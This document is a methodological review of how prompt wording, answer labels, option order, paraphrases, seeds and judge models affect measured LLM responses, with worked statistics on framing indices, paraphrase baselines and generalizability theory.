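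They conclude that the open models attend to "rob the store" and overlook "not". But with the normalisation undone, the open models disagreed with 71% of the plain proposals and 80% of the negated ones, which a general preference for answering "disagree" could also explain. A model that always answered "disagree" would have an endorsement rate of 0 for the plain framing and 1 for the negated one, so it would get the maximum score of 1 regardless of the scenario. The prompt also always listed "agree" before "disagree", so a preference for the last option would produce the same pattern.

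Elkins and Chun also report that the index rose from 0.67 to 0.80 when they lowered the temperature to 0, and infer that random sampling partly hides the problem. The difference was far from statistically significant (p = 0.875). Lowering the temperature would probably also raise the index somewhat even if the model's preferences stayed the same. If endorsement is 45% under one framing and 55% under another, the gap grows from 10 points to 100 when the model always gives its most likely answer.

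### Do the four framings ask the same thing?

Normalisation treats rejecting "they should not do it" as agreeing that they should, but an action can be permissible without being required. In another scenario, a parent in poverty must choose between a well-paid job making weapons and a badly paid one that fits their pacifist values. A reader who thinks either choice is acceptable should disagree with both "should take the weapons job" and "should not take it". The index would score this coherent view as completely unstable, and the scenario is one of the four that Elkins and Chun class as high-risk.

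The two goal framings differ more from the plain framing than the negated one does. Someone who rejects the statement that the family should not save their daughter may be thinking of the daughter, and may still hope for a way to pay that involves no robbery. Much of the index may come from these two framings. Average endorsement moved by 15 points between the plain and negated framings in US commercial models, and by 4 points in Chinese ones. Across all four framings, the ranges were 36 and 22 points, respectively.

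*Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* (2026) checks these assumptions using the same scenarios and framings with 16 models. Two people coded 198 replies, including the reasons each model gave after its decision. They put only one reply in the category "permissible, not required", so the logical gap seems to have mattered little. A different error was much more common. Of the 102 replies that normalisation counted as endorsing the action, 39 did not support it, and 25 of those opposed it. For example, a model might "disagree" that the repairman should not rob the store and then argue against robbery. Such contradictions between decision and reasoning appeared in 32% of the coded replies from small open models, but in at most 5% of those from either commercial group.

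Correcting for this changes the result considerably. With normalised answers, average endorsement across the 16 models was roughly 28% for the plain framing, 42% for the negated one and 65% for the negated goal. With human coding, the estimates were 34%, 26% and 42%. Adding "not" therefore raised endorsement when answers were normalised but lowered it when humans coded them. The human estimates are imprecise because only 48 of the coded replies answered a plain or goal framing. Still, they give good reason to doubt that "not" makes models approve of robbery.

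*Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* also corrects for the upward bias in any spread score. The correction reduced Gemini 3 Flash's index from 0.18 to 0.07. The paper also adds a signed measure, p₀ + p₁ − 1, where p₀ is the rate of agreement with "should" and p₁ the rate of agreement with "should not". This measure was −0.54 for the small open models, −0.08 for US commercial models and +0.16 for Chinese ones. A negative value means a model tends to disagree with both proposals. The sign alone can't distinguish a model that overlooks "not" from one with a general bias toward disagreeing.

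### A stance measured without yes or no

Huang varied these causes independently to separate their effects. In each of the study's 20 moral dilemmas, one course of action causes harm or breaks a moral rule for the greater good, and the other follows the rule. Huang tested ten Claude, GPT and Gemini models at various reasoning settings, making about 1.35 million calls across 23 configurations.

To tell a pull from an opinion, Huang first estimated each model's opinion without using yes/no answers. The models rated how acceptable each course was, in a new conversation each time. The rating questions came in 24 versions, which combined two numerical scales (0 to 10 and 0 to 100), three wordings ("acceptable", "right" and "should"), two directions for the scale and the two courses. The stance θ is the average rating of the rule-breaking course minus that of the other, with both converted to a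 scale from 0 to 1, so a stance of 0 means the two are tied. If a model's average rating is 7 out of 10 for breaking the rule and 4 for following it, its stance is 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3.

The versions agreed fairly well. Their stance estimates for the same dilemma typically differed by 0.10 to 0.21, depending on the configuration, while estimates for different dilemmas spanned at least 1.35 points of the 2-point range from −1 to 1. But the versions could still share a bias. Taking the difference between ratings cancels a general reluctance to give high ratings, but not a reluctance to call a harmful act acceptable, whatever the scale. The free-text decisions described earlier offer some reassurance, since they involve no ratings and correlate well with θ.

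### Flip pairs, words and positions

The basic unit of the design is the flip pair, two versions of a question that differ in one respect. For example, a model is asked "Do you approve?" and "Do you oppose?" about the rule-breaking course. Let p₊ be the probability that it supports that course when "yes" is the supporting answer, and p₋ the probability when "no" is. Then

z = p₊ + p₋ − 1 and b = p₊ − p₋.

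Suppose a model answers "yes" to the "approve" question 70% of the time and to the "oppose" question 60% of the time. It then supports the course in 70% of its answers to the first question and 40% of its answers to the second, so z = 0.1 and b = 0.3. The model leans slightly towards the course (z) and more strongly towards saying "yes" (b). Here b is the same quantity as the signed measure p₀ + p₁ − 1, because p₁ is the rate of agreement with the negative proposal, which equals 1 − p₋.

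The pull of 0.3 may still combine a liking for the word "yes" with a liking for whichever option comes first. Huang therefore repeated each pair with "no" listed before "yes". If d₁ is the pull when "yes" comes first and d₂ the pull when "no" does, then

word = (d₁ + d₂)/2 and position = (d₁ − d₂)/2.

If b falls from 0.3 to 0.1 when "no" comes first, the word term is 0.2 and the position term is 0.1. They add up to the original 0.3, which Huang calls the apparent pull. A researcher who used only one order would see only this total.

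### Neutral labels and the affirmative verdict

Even the word term mixes two things, since "yes" is both a word and a verdict. To separate them, Huang replaced the answer words with letters. In one version, Huang asks whether the model approves, with "A" for yes and "B" for no. The others swap the letters, the order of the options, the verbs "approve" and "oppose", or some combination of these, making eight versions in all. Across the eight, the affirmative answer is A as often as B, comes first as often as last, and supports each course equally often. A model with no bias toward affirming would therefore give the affirmative answer half the time. Huang calls any excess verdict attachment, which is 0 for an even split and 1 for a model that always affirms.

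The table shows four models with reasoning off. Positive numbers are pulls towards "yes", towards the first option and towards affirming.

| Model | Apparent pull | Word | Position | Verdict attachment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.91 | −0.70 | −0.21 | +0.04 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.74 | −0.40 | −0.33 | +0.03 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | +0.07 | +0.11 | −0.04 | +0.26 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | −0.08 | −0.03 | −0.05 | +0.42 |

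An apparent pull of −0.91 means that Sonnet 4.5 answered "yes" only about 5% of the time, although "yes" supported each course equally often. Its answers in the letter format suggest that these "no" answers reflect the answer word more than a moral view. Two "no" answers would be coherent if the model neither approved nor opposed, but it should then also have tended to choose the negative answer when a letter stood for it. It did not, and instead chose B about 70% of the time, whichever verdict B stood for. The letter result is less secure than the others because it covers only 11 dilemmas and 46% of the planned sets of answers. Huang's program could not read enough of the rest.

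GPT-5.6-Luna, an OpenAI model, would pass an ordinary test with reversed questions because it answered "yes" 46% of the time, close to an even split. But when it answered with letters, it chose the affirmative option 71% of the time. It also favored the affirmative option when answering with numbers, plus and minus signs, Chinese words, and the phrases "I do" and "I do not".

A pull toward the affirmative verdict should have produced more "yes" answers too. The other labels give little support to the idea that a pull away from the word "yes" cancelled this effect, since Luna had almost no preference between the Chinese words for yes and no (+0.02) and favored "I do" (+0.29). It seems more likely that the pull toward the affirmative arises when a model has to translate its verdict into a label.

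The result also depends on how the question is reversed. In a follow-up, Huang replaced "approve" and "oppose" with two complete questions, each worded so that "yes" supported a different course. Luna's verdict attachment fell from +0.42 to +0.13, with a confidence interval that included zero, and its word term changed from −0.03 to −0.29. Sonnet 4.5's apparent pull hardly changed, at −0.96. Luna's attachment is therefore specific to answering approve/oppose questions with labels, and Huang limits the claim in the same way.

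Measuring the components separately also reveals changes that a single score would miss. When Luna used more reasoning, its apparent pull stayed between −0.07 and −0.09 while its verdict attachment fell from 0.42 to 0.32 and then 0.22. Huang put a set of matched questions to Claude Sonnet 4.6 in June 2026 and again in August, under the same model name. The order effect roughly halved, but the difference between "approve" and "oppose" stayed the same to three decimal places.

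Every configuration had at least one component whose 95% interval excluded zero. This can easily happen by chance with 12 components per configuration, but 20 of the 23 still had such a component after a correction for the number of tests and the removal of effects of 0.05 or less.

### When a settled opinion hides a pull

A pull can be strong and still leave nearly every answer unchanged, if the model's opinion is firm enough. To allow for this, Huang fits a curve that relates a model's answers to its stance:

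p± = σ((θ ± m)/s), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

The parameter m is the strength of the pull, in the same units as the stance. The smaller s is, the more abruptly the model's answers switch from one course to the other as its stance passes the tie. With m = 0.2 and s = 0.1, the effect of the pull varies greatly between dilemmas.

| Stance θ | p₊ | p₋ | Observed pull b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.76 |
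| 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.27 | 0.68 |
| 0.4 | 0.998 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| 0.8 | 0.99995 | 0.998 | 0.002 |

The format often decides the answer at a stance of 0.1, but at 0.8 saturation makes the same pull almost invisible. A researcher who tested only dilemmas with a stance near 0.8 would wrongly conclude that the format has no influence. In log-odds, the gap is 2m/s = 4 in every row, which makes log-odds useful for comparing models. A pull can also be hard to detect when the model is indecisive. If s were 1 instead of 0.1, b at a stance of 0.1 would be only 0.10, because the model would answer nearly at random in both versions.

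Three configurations had small apparent pulls for different reasons. With reasoning off, GPT-5.4-mini was close to a tie on 17 of 18 dilemmas, so a strong pull would have shown. The estimate of m for its word term was −0.03 (interval −0.12 to 0.09). Gemini 3 Flash was close to a tie on only three dilemmas, and the fit suggests that sizeable word and position pulls opposed each other. Claude Opus 5 at maximum reasoning switched so abruptly (s = 0.03) that the data could not determine m well.

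The Syntactic Variation Index has the same weakness. Elkins and Chun found almost no effect of framing in a scenario about breaking a patient's confidentiality to report a planned assault. They suggest that clearer moral consensus in the training data may explain this. If so, framing may influence the models as much there as elsewhere, but they may favor one answer too strongly for the effect to show.

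The parameter s differs from the sampling temperature, which was 1 for every model while s ranged from 0.03 to 0.95. Reasoning cut s by about half in two open models whose token probabilities Huang could inspect, but it did not change how the program sampled from those probabilities.

Huang also tested whether the curve could predict new results. Huang used the curve fitted to the original dilemmas, along with ratings of ten new ones, to forecast Claude Haiku 4.5's yes/no answers to the new dilemmas before decoding any of them.

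| Component | Average on the original dilemmas | Forecast for the new ones | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word | −0.40 | −0.44 | −0.49 |
| Position | −0.33 | −0.37 | −0.32 |

The averages were close, but the forecasts for individual dilemmas were poor, with correlations of 0.20 for the word term and 0.39 for position. For position, reusing the old average would have been more accurate. The curve is a good explanation of why small pulls need careful reading, but it has not yet been shown to predict a model's behaviour on a particular question.

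### How far the results extend

Huang's study used 1.35 million calls, but each comparison rests on at most 18 dilemmas, excluding the two veterinary cases. More calls make the result for each dilemma more precise but don't show how other dilemmas would turn out. The 18 dilemmas come from only 12 stories, because several stories appear in more than one version, such as one about acting and one about failing to act. In Huang's simulations, the 95% intervals contained the true value about 90% of the time on average, so results whose intervals barely exclude zero deserve little weight.

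The dilemmas are all moral ones, but similar pulls appear in other tasks. In *Prompt architecture induces methodological artifacts in large language models*, Brucks and Toubia (2025) asked GPT-4 which of two sets of items, such as countries, was closer to a third. They crossed five features of the prompt, including labels, order and whether it asked for the "closer" or the "farther" set, to give 32 versions of each question. The model chose the first option 54% of the time when the sets were labelled with letters and 73% when they were labelled with symbols. Using symbols to avoid a preference for certain letters thus made the order effect much stronger. With the most ordinary prompt, which listed the sets as A, B and C and asked which was closer, GPT-4 chose B 92% of the time.

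Brucks and Toubia found that telling the model the order and labels were random did not help. Averaging over all combinations of order and label canceled both biases, but it requires several prompts for every question.

Estimating a model's preference for each answer once and subtracting it takes less computation. Bhatt and Ivanova (2026) did this in *RBCorr* for 12 open models on yes/no, entailment and multiple-choice questions, which removed the bias and improved accuracy. However, their correction based on token probabilities depended heavily on the model, dataset and prompt format, so a researcher who changes any of these would have to estimate it again.

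## How much would any harmless rewording change the answers?

A model with no preference for any answer word or position can still change its answer just because the prompt's wording has changed. Suppose a researcher replaces "he" with "she" in a medical question and the model gives a different diagnosis. The patient's gender may be the reason, but the model might also have changed its answer if the researcher had replaced "somewhat" with "fairly". To tell these explanations apart, the researcher needs a paraphrase baseline, which is how much harmless rewording of similar extent changes the answers.

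*Compared to What?*, by Yang, Levy and colleagues, shows why the effect of a change in wording should be compared with that of a harmless rewording. They took 919 diagnosis questions from MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, and left out those where gender is clinically relevant. Swapping the patient's gender changed 14.9% of the answers of a DeepSeek model with 8 billion parameters. They then had GPT-5.2 reword one random sentence in each original question, editing about as many tokens as the swap had. This changed 14.1% of the answers, and the difference between the two rates was not statistically significant (p = 0.27). For a model with 70 billion parameters, the rates were 7.4% and 6.0%, a significant difference (p = 0.04). Gender does seem to affect the larger model's answers, but the raw figure of 7.4% greatly overstates how much.

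Changing a patient's gender in a prompt requires changing some words, and there are many ways to do it. A researcher could swap the pronouns or add the line "Patient gender: female". If these edits lead to different answers, "the effect of gender" has no single value. Researchers in causal inference call such an edit a compound treatment because it combines the intended change with incidental changes to vocabulary and sentence structure.

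One remedy is to word the factor in several ways and check that the effect is stable. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026) tested five levels of instruction, from prohibitive to permissive, each worded in three ways. Across the three wordings, the effect of moving up a level was 0.095, 0.092 and 0.078 in one task and 0.034, 0.031 and 0.029 in the other. Yang and colleagues instead compare the average effect of an edit with the effect of a harmless one.

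### Three controls

| Control | What it measures | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the same prompt | Random variation in the output | The text stays the same, so sensitivity to editing doesn't show |
| Add an irrelevant sentence | Sensitivity to a small addition | The addition may be much smaller than the edit under study |
| Paraphrase with a matched number of edited tokens | Sensitivity to rewording of the same extent | The paraphrase may change the meaning |

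It is hard to be sure that an added sentence is irrelevant. In one experiment, Yang and colleagues added "A family member came with me to the appointment." This implies that the patient is already seeing a doctor, and one of the questions was whether the patient needed to see one.

*Jagged Judges* (2026) avoids this problem by adding a string of random characters that the model is told to ignore. The paper argues that paraphrases are unsuitable for judging whether content breaks a policy, because the policy's exact wording can decide the case. That is a good reason to use random characters for this task, but they don't resemble a rewording, so a model may react to them differently.

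Yang and colleagues match each paraphrase to an edit by the percentage of tokens changed. They count the fewest token insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn the original into the new version, and divide by the length of the original. In one 58-token question, a patient asks about arms that sometimes ache after a sneeze. Swapping the patient's gender changes one token, or 1.7%, and so does the matched paraphrase, which replaces "somewhat" with "fairly". GPT-5.2 gets up to 50 attempts to write a paraphrase within half a percentage point of the edit's percentage. If it fails, the researchers normally use the closest attempt that doesn't exceed that percentage.

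They also tested whether matching is necessary. GPT-5.2 paraphrased 100 patient descriptions at five levels, editing from 5% to 60% of tokens, and Llama 3.1 8B answered yes/no questions about them. Its flip rate rose from 6% to 14% on whether the patient could manage at home, and from 5% to 13% on whether the patient should see a doctor. Each rise is only eight answers, so its exact size is uncertain. The rate didn't rise on a third question, about tests and referrals, but the model answered "yes" 99% of the time, which left little room for change.

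### How the tests work

Let p be an original prompt, p′ the version with the edit under study and p″ the matched paraphrase. If D is a divergence between the model's answer probabilities for two prompts, the excess for item i is

eᵢ = D(pᵢ, pᵢ′) − D(pᵢ, pᵢ″).

A paired t-test divides the average excess by its standard error. If 100 questions have an average excess of 0.010 and a standard deviation of 0.050, the standard error is 0.005 and t is 2, which gives a one-sided p-value of about 0.02. Some questions are unstable under any edit, so comparing each question with itself makes the test more sensitive.

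A flip rate is a single number for the whole dataset, so Yang and colleagues use a bootstrap test to check whether the edit under study flips more answers than a paraphrase does. They draw N questions at random from the N available, allowing repeats, and keep each question together with both of its edited versions. They then recalculate the difference between the two flip rates. They repeat this 1,000 times, and the p-value is the share of samples in which the edit flipped no more answers than the paraphrase did.

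Neither test shows the direction of a change. For that, they use a regression on the log-odds of one answer:

Δᵢ = βgᵢ + εᵢ,

where Δᵢ is the log-odds after the gender swap minus the log-odds after the paraphrase, εᵢ is random error, and gᵢ is +1 for a swap to female and −1 for a swap to male. Suppose the question is whether a biography describes a professor. If the log-odds of "professor" fall by 0.6 when a man becomes a woman and rise by 0.4 when a woman becomes a man, then β = −0.5. With equal numbers of each swap, any shift common to both directions cancels out.

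### Patients described in different styles

Yang and colleagues used the baseline to recheck a study of MedPerturb, a dataset of 100 patient descriptions. The original study concluded that gender and writing style influence models' treatment decisions more than those of human experts. Its four edits swapped the patient's gender, removed it, added uncertain phrases such as "I think", or added expressive language such as "really". The models answered the three questions about home care, seeing a doctor, and tests or referrals.

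With two Llama models and five scores, this made 120 tests (4 × 3 × 2 × 5). The scores were the flip rate, the two divergences, and two measures of agreement between the answers before and after an edit, mutual information and the phi coefficient. After correction for the number of tests, only five were significant, all of them for expressive language and the smaller model. Expressive language raised that model's flip rate on the home care question to 17 points above the baseline. Neither gender edit differed significantly from the baseline on any question.

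Expressive language appeared to have a larger effect when the control was the irrelevant sentence. On home care, its flip rate was 26 percentage points above the control for the smaller model and 10 points above it for the larger one. Much of this difference is probably due to the size of the edits. The median expressive edit changed a number of tokens equal to 53% of the original's length, while the control added one short sentence.

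The results for gender are more secure than those for style, because 196 of the 200 paraphrases for the gender edits matched their targets. For edits of more than 20%, nearly all of them stylistic, only 43 of 196 paraphrases matched, and the rest were too small. An edit can more easily exceed a baseline that is too small, so the tests that found no effect of style are more convincing and the five significant results are less so.

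Long paraphrases may also add information. In the one written to match the expressive version of the sneezing question, the pain is "more of an ache than a sharp stab" and the user asks whether it is "urgent". Neither detail was in the original, and both could affect a decision about whether to see a doctor.

Comparing the edits only with repeated answers to the same prompt would have led to a different conclusion. Yang and colleagues drew ten answers to each prompt at a temperature of 0.7, then shuffled the answers to the original and edited prompts to see how large a difference chance would produce. In 14 of the 24 combinations of edit, question and model, the edit changed the answers by more than chance could explain. In 12 of those 14, the change did not exceed the paraphrase baseline on any score.

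The stricter baseline probably explains only part of this drop. The test against repeats detects any difference between two sets of answers, whereas the test against paraphrases requires one edit to cause more change than another. The tests also used different data, and the researchers don't try to separate these explanations.

### Can the method detect a real effect?

A test that rejects nearly everything could be too strict. As a positive control, Yang and colleagues swapped the patient's gender and asked, "Is this patient male?" The smaller Llama model changed its answer for 87% of patients and the larger one for 96%, and every score detected the effect. As a negative control, they asked the same question after adding a year to the patient's age. For the smaller model, four of the five scores showed no significant effect, and the fifth was barely significant (p = 0.046).

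The positive control is an easy test, because the correct answer reverses. Simulations tested smaller effects. They started from the models' real log-odds and added random noise to represent harmless rewording, plus extra noise to represent the edit under study. Divergences detected moderate effects reliably, while the detection rates for the flip rate, mutual information and phi stayed close to the 5% expected by chance. When 99 of 100 answers were "yes", mutual information and phi detected nothing at any effect size. With no real effect, the tests gave a false alarm 4.3% of the time on average.

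The simulations probably exaggerate the flip rate's weakness somewhat, because they used one random answer per prompt, while the main experiment used the majority of three. But flip rates do miss changes in confidence, which is a sound explanation for the difference.

An experiment on occupational bias shows the same thing with real data. Yang and colleagues took professional biographies of 4,472 people from the Bias-in-Bios dataset and asked two Qwen3 models whether each person was a professor or a nurse. Changing the person's gender to female lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5 in both models. In the larger model, however, it changed the answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than a paraphrase did.

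A shift of −0.5 in the log-odds multiplies the odds by 0.61, which would lower a probability of 50% to 38%. But the models were nearly certain about most biographies (their log-odds had a standard deviation of 15 to 20), so a shift this small rarely changed the answer.

### When the direction matters

The direction of a shift in answers also matters when interpreting a null result. Yang and colleagues reanalysed DiscrimEval, a set of decisions about people, using 70 scenarios and 14 changes to a profile of a white 60-year-old man. Describing the person as Black raised the log-odds of a "yes" from Llama 3.1 70B by 1.00 on average, but none of the 14 changes exceeded the paraphrase baseline.

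All of these tests compared the size of the changes, not their direction. Suppose a change of race raises the log-odds by 1 in every scenario, while a paraphrase raises them by 1 in half the scenarios and lowers them by 1 in the rest. The changes are equally large, but only the change of race has a consistent direction, so the null result doesn't rule out a consistent bias. The researchers left out their regression because the profiles differ from a single reference and don't form two-way swaps, but they could still have run a paired test of signed changes.

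Their analysis of Q-Pain, a set of 50 cases about pain treatment, has a related weakness. For GPT-2 Large, an old and small model, five of 28 comparisons between demographic groups were significant, and in four of those five the matched paraphrase also had a significant effect. This casts doubt on the demographic effects, but two effects can both be significant without being equal. A later regression compared the groups directly with the matched paraphrase and found no significant racial bias.

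### Applying the baseline to framings

A study of framing can use the same approach if it words each frame in at least two ways. Suppose a model recommends an operation this often:

| Frame | First wording | Second wording |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of survival | 80% | 76% |
| Chance of death | 60% | 64% |

Rewording within the same frame changes the share by 4 points. The four ways of pairing a survival wording with a death wording give differences of 20, 16, 16 and 12 points, so the framing effect averages 16 points, four times the change from rewording. For a fair comparison, the two survival wordings should differ from each other by about as many tokens as a survival wording differs from a death wording.

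One pair of wordings is not enough to measure the effect of framing. In Chandramouli and Gernand's study, the gap between answers to gain and loss wordings varied across the original scenarios and two paraphrases, by 7 to 50 points depending on the model.

*Framing Matters* (Hwang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used paraphrases as a baseline for three kinds of framing in moral, medical, legal and personal dilemmas. The framed versions highlighted a particular value, described one option's consequences as immediate and the other's as distant, or made one option more vivid. The table gives the average flip rate for each framing, followed by the rate for paraphrases.

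| Framing | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values | 39.9% v 18.0% | 36.3% v 21.4% | 47.2% v 21.5% |
| Time | 30.2% v 23.3% | 23.0% v 15.9% | 37.9% v 19.8% |
| Vividness | 17.4% v 18.5% | 8.6% v 11.3% | 14.0% v 14.0% |

Vivid language changed 17.4% of answers, but paraphrases changed answers at least as often. Without that baseline, the 17.4% would look like a framing effect. Time framing changed more answers than paraphrases did on average, but on moral dilemmas it changed fewer in two of the three models.

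The result for values is the strongest, but part of it may come from new information. In one original scenario, sacrificing a child would prevent a disaster. In the rewritten version, the sacrifice is "the one action that will prevent it", which rules out any alternative. The paraphrases also came from translating the text into another language and back, without matching edited tokens, so they may have been smaller edits than the value framings.

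*Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) described the same odds as a chance of success or a chance of failure in 32 scenarios. Three models recommended for or against an action or said they were uncertain. Their recommendations differed in 34.3% of comparisons between the two frames and, as a control, in 7.1% of comparisons between repeats of the same prompt. These prompts were conversational paraphrases of the original templates, which had produced a similar difference between frames. The framing effect therefore exceeds sampling noise and survives rewording. Comparing it with the effect of harmless rewording would also require knowing how often two success wordings of the same scenario lead to different recommendations.

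*Silent Arbitration* (2026) gives models two conflicting instructions of equal authority and measures how much their responses change when the conflict is framed differently and when it is paraphrased within the same frame. Depending on the model, the average total variation distance was 0.244 to 0.339 between the three frames and 0.023 to 0.075 for paraphrases. However, the paraphrases changed only the phrase connecting the two instructions and covered only one of the three frames, so a matched baseline would probably be higher.

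### When the baseline misleads

Paraphrases that change the meaning can make the baseline too high, so a real effect may not exceed it. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this risk, especially in medicine, where a small change in wording can make a symptom seem more serious.

Paraphrases can also push answers in one direction. In *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), rewording an English political questionnaire moved four models' economic scores in the same direction, by 0.9 to 2.5 points. A researcher who used that rewording as a neutral control would be comparing two texts that both slant the answers.

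This is easier to notice with several independently written sets of rewordings. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) generated three sets of edits for a test of hiring bias. Its estimates for nine concepts had an average standard deviation of 0.64 percentage points across the sets, and none changed sign.

An edit may also have an effect even if its flip rate doesn't significantly exceed the baseline. For the smaller model on MedQA, the p-value of 0.27 implies a 95% confidence interval for the excess flip rate of roughly −2 to +3 points, so gender could still be changing some answers. MedPerturb is much less precise. If two edits each flip 10% of 100 answers independently, the standard error of the difference is √(2 × 0.1 × 0.9 / 100), or 4.2 points. After correcting for the number of tests, an excess would have to be about 11 points to be significant. Studies should report the confidence interval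 as well as whether the test was significant.

The most sensitive scores also require token probabilities, which some providers, including Anthropic, withhold, so researchers may have to estimate them from many repeats.

### Comparing prompts with seeds

A simpler check compares the variation across prompts with the variation across seeds. A seed is the number that starts a program's sequence of random choices, so a new seed gives a new repeat. Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ReJump*, used this check on a method in which Gemini 2.5 Pro reads another model's reasoning and maps its steps. They ran the original instructions with three seeds, then kept the seed fixed and ran three versions of the instructions: the original, one with parts reordered and one rephrased. For each score that the method produces,

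prompt sensitivity = standard deviation across prompts / standard deviation across seeds.

A ratio near 1 means that rewording the instructions changes the score about as much as using the same instructions again does, which Zeng and colleagues regard as a sign of robustness. For six scores and two models, the ratios ranged from 0.82 to 1.45.

If the noise is the same in both sets of runs, the highest value, 1.45, means that wording affects the results slightly more than chance does. Results from different prompts vary because of both wording and sampling noise, so the variance due to wording is 1.45² − 1 = 1.1 times the variance due to noise.

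Three runs are also very few for estimating a standard deviation. If each run gave one normally distributed result and wording had no effect, 95% of ratios would fall between 0.16 and 6.2. The published ratios are much closer together, which suggests that each one averages over many pieces of reasoning.

A ratio near 1 can also result from noisy repeats. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) found standard deviations of 5 to 15 percentage points across seeds on mathematics tests, with the most variation on the smallest tests. If seeds produce a standard deviation of 10 points and wording adds one of 5, the ratio is only 1.12. If the seed deviation is 1 point instead, the same wording effect gives a ratio of 5.1. Studies should therefore publish both standard deviations along with the ratio.

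Not every provider lets users set a seed. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) dealt with this by running GPT-5.2 five times on the same prompts and comparing the variation between runs with the variation between demographic cues.

Whether results vary more between prompts than between repeated answers to the same prompt also depends on the task. *p1* (2026) varied the general instructions that precede a question. The choice of instructions made more difference than repetition on IFBench, a test of following instructions, but less on AIME, a mathematics competition.

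## How many phrasings, questions and repeats does an estimate need?

Comparing prompts with seeds splits the variation in a score into two parts, and generalizability theory can split it into more. Lee Cronbach, Nageswari Rajaratnam and Goldine Gleser introduced the theory in 1963 to study the reliability of tests. It suits any score that depends on several choices, such as which questions researchers ask, how they word them and who marks the answers. Researchers first estimate how much variation each choice adds, then use the estimates to predict how precise a different design would be.

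### The variance of an average score

Suppose a benchmark contains many questions, or items, like the one about the lorry. Each answer scores 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and each phrasing is a template that researchers apply to every item. Scores vary for four reasons. Some items are harder than others. A phrasing may make all the items slightly easier or harder. It may also raise scores on some items and lower them on others, which is called the item-by-phrasing interaction. Repeats of the same prompt can also give different answers. The variance from each source is called a variance component, written σ².

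With N items, V phrasings and R repeats of every combination, the variance of the average score is

Var = σ²(item)/N + σ²(phrasing)/V + σ²(item × phrasing)/(NV) + σ²(repeat)/(NVR).

The standard error is the square root of this. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) uses a longer version of the formula, with terms for judges, temperatures and tested models, and calls the approach total evaluation error.

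For example, the variance components might be 0.10 for items, 0.002 for phrasings, 0.02 for their interaction and 0.05 for repeats. They add up to 0.172, which is about the variance of right/wrong scores for a model that is right 78% of the time.

| Items | Phrasings | Repeats | Answers to collect | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1 | 1 | 500 | 0.048 |
| 500 | 1 | 10 | 5,000 | 0.047 |
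| 5,000 | 1 | 1 | 5,000 | 0.045 |
| 500 | 10 | 1 | 5,000 | 0.020 |

The phrasing component is the smallest of the four, but it accounts for 0.002 of the total variance of 0.00234 when only one phrasing is used, because the formula divides it only by the number of phrasings. Using ten times as many items therefore barely improves the estimate, while using ten phrasings instead of one cuts the error by more than half for the same total number of answers.

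For a fixed number of answers, the best ratio of items to phrasings is σ²(item)/σ²(phrasing), here 50 to 1. With 5,000 answers, that means 500 items and ten phrasings. Adding repeats helps least, since a new item or phrasing reduces the repeat term just as much and reduces another term too. On 200 MMLU questions, Messing found that asking each question three times in one phrasing gave an error 1.6 to 2.4 times as large as using all the questions first and then adding phrasings.

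The formula also shows how a confidence interval can be too narrow. A researcher who uses one phrasing and calculates the standard error from the spread across 500 items gets 0.018 instead of 0.048. If phrasing effects are normally distributed, the resulting 95% interval contains the average over all phrasings only about 55% of the time. With 5,000 items, that falls to 20%, because the interval narrows around the score for that one phrasing. Messing found the same pattern in votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose the better of two replies. When one judge model with one prompt replaced the voters, coverage had dropped to 78% by 2,000 matches. *Beyond the Singular* (2025) models a benchmark with only items and repeats as sources of error, so in that model adding items shrinks all the error, but this holds only for conclusions about one wording.

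The problem is smaller when every item has its own paraphrases, as in Faghih and colleagues' study. An awkward wording then affects only one item, so the phrasing effects average out as items are added. With 500 items, each in one wording, the standard error in the example would be 0.019. But if one model wrote all the paraphrases, they may share a style that affects every item, and that part of the error won't average out.

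Whether phrasing counts as error depends on the claim. According to *Modern applications of cross-classified random effects models in social and behavioral research*, a source of variation is random if researchers want to generalise beyond the examples they tested, and fixed if they don't. A company that always uses the same template can treat it as fixed and drop the phrasing term. Someone who claims that a model "scores 78% on this benchmark" without naming a template has to keep the term, because the claim also covers phrasings that weren't tested.

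### Judges

Judge models add variation in the same way. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, analysed 350,000 judgments of replies from 42 systems, which were 14 models with three prompt configurations each. Some judges favoured particular systems more than other judges did, and asking more questions doesn't average out that kind of disagreement. With a single judge and unlimited items, the reliability of the comparison approaches

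σ²(system) / [σ²(system) + σ²(system × judge)],

where 1 would mean that all the observed differences between systems are real. On MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions, this ceiling was 0.798 for six current judge models, just under the conventional threshold of 0.8. Reaching the threshold took five judges. The ceiling was only 0.600 when the panel also included three other judges, one of them deliberately weak, so it depends on which judges a researcher would accept.

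Changing the task can help more than adding judges. When Anand asked judges to choose between two replies instead of rating each from 0 to 5, the ceiling rose to 0.986. However, a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its reply came first, so researchers have to present each pair in both orders.

Using few phrasings can limit the precision of comparisons between models in the same way. A template that lowers two models' scores equally doesn't change the difference between them. But if the two models' phrasing effects are independent, each with a variance of 0.002, the standard error of the difference is at least √0.004, or 6.3 points, with one phrasing and at least 2 points with ten.

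Averaging over judges and prompts can't remove an error they all share. Hardy and Kim (2026), in *Knowledge without Wisdom*, had 16 models rate transcripts of mathematics lessons and compared the ratings with how much the pupils learned. The choice of model and prompt reliably explained only 15% of the error, and much of the rest was common to all the models.

### Measuring the sensitivity itself

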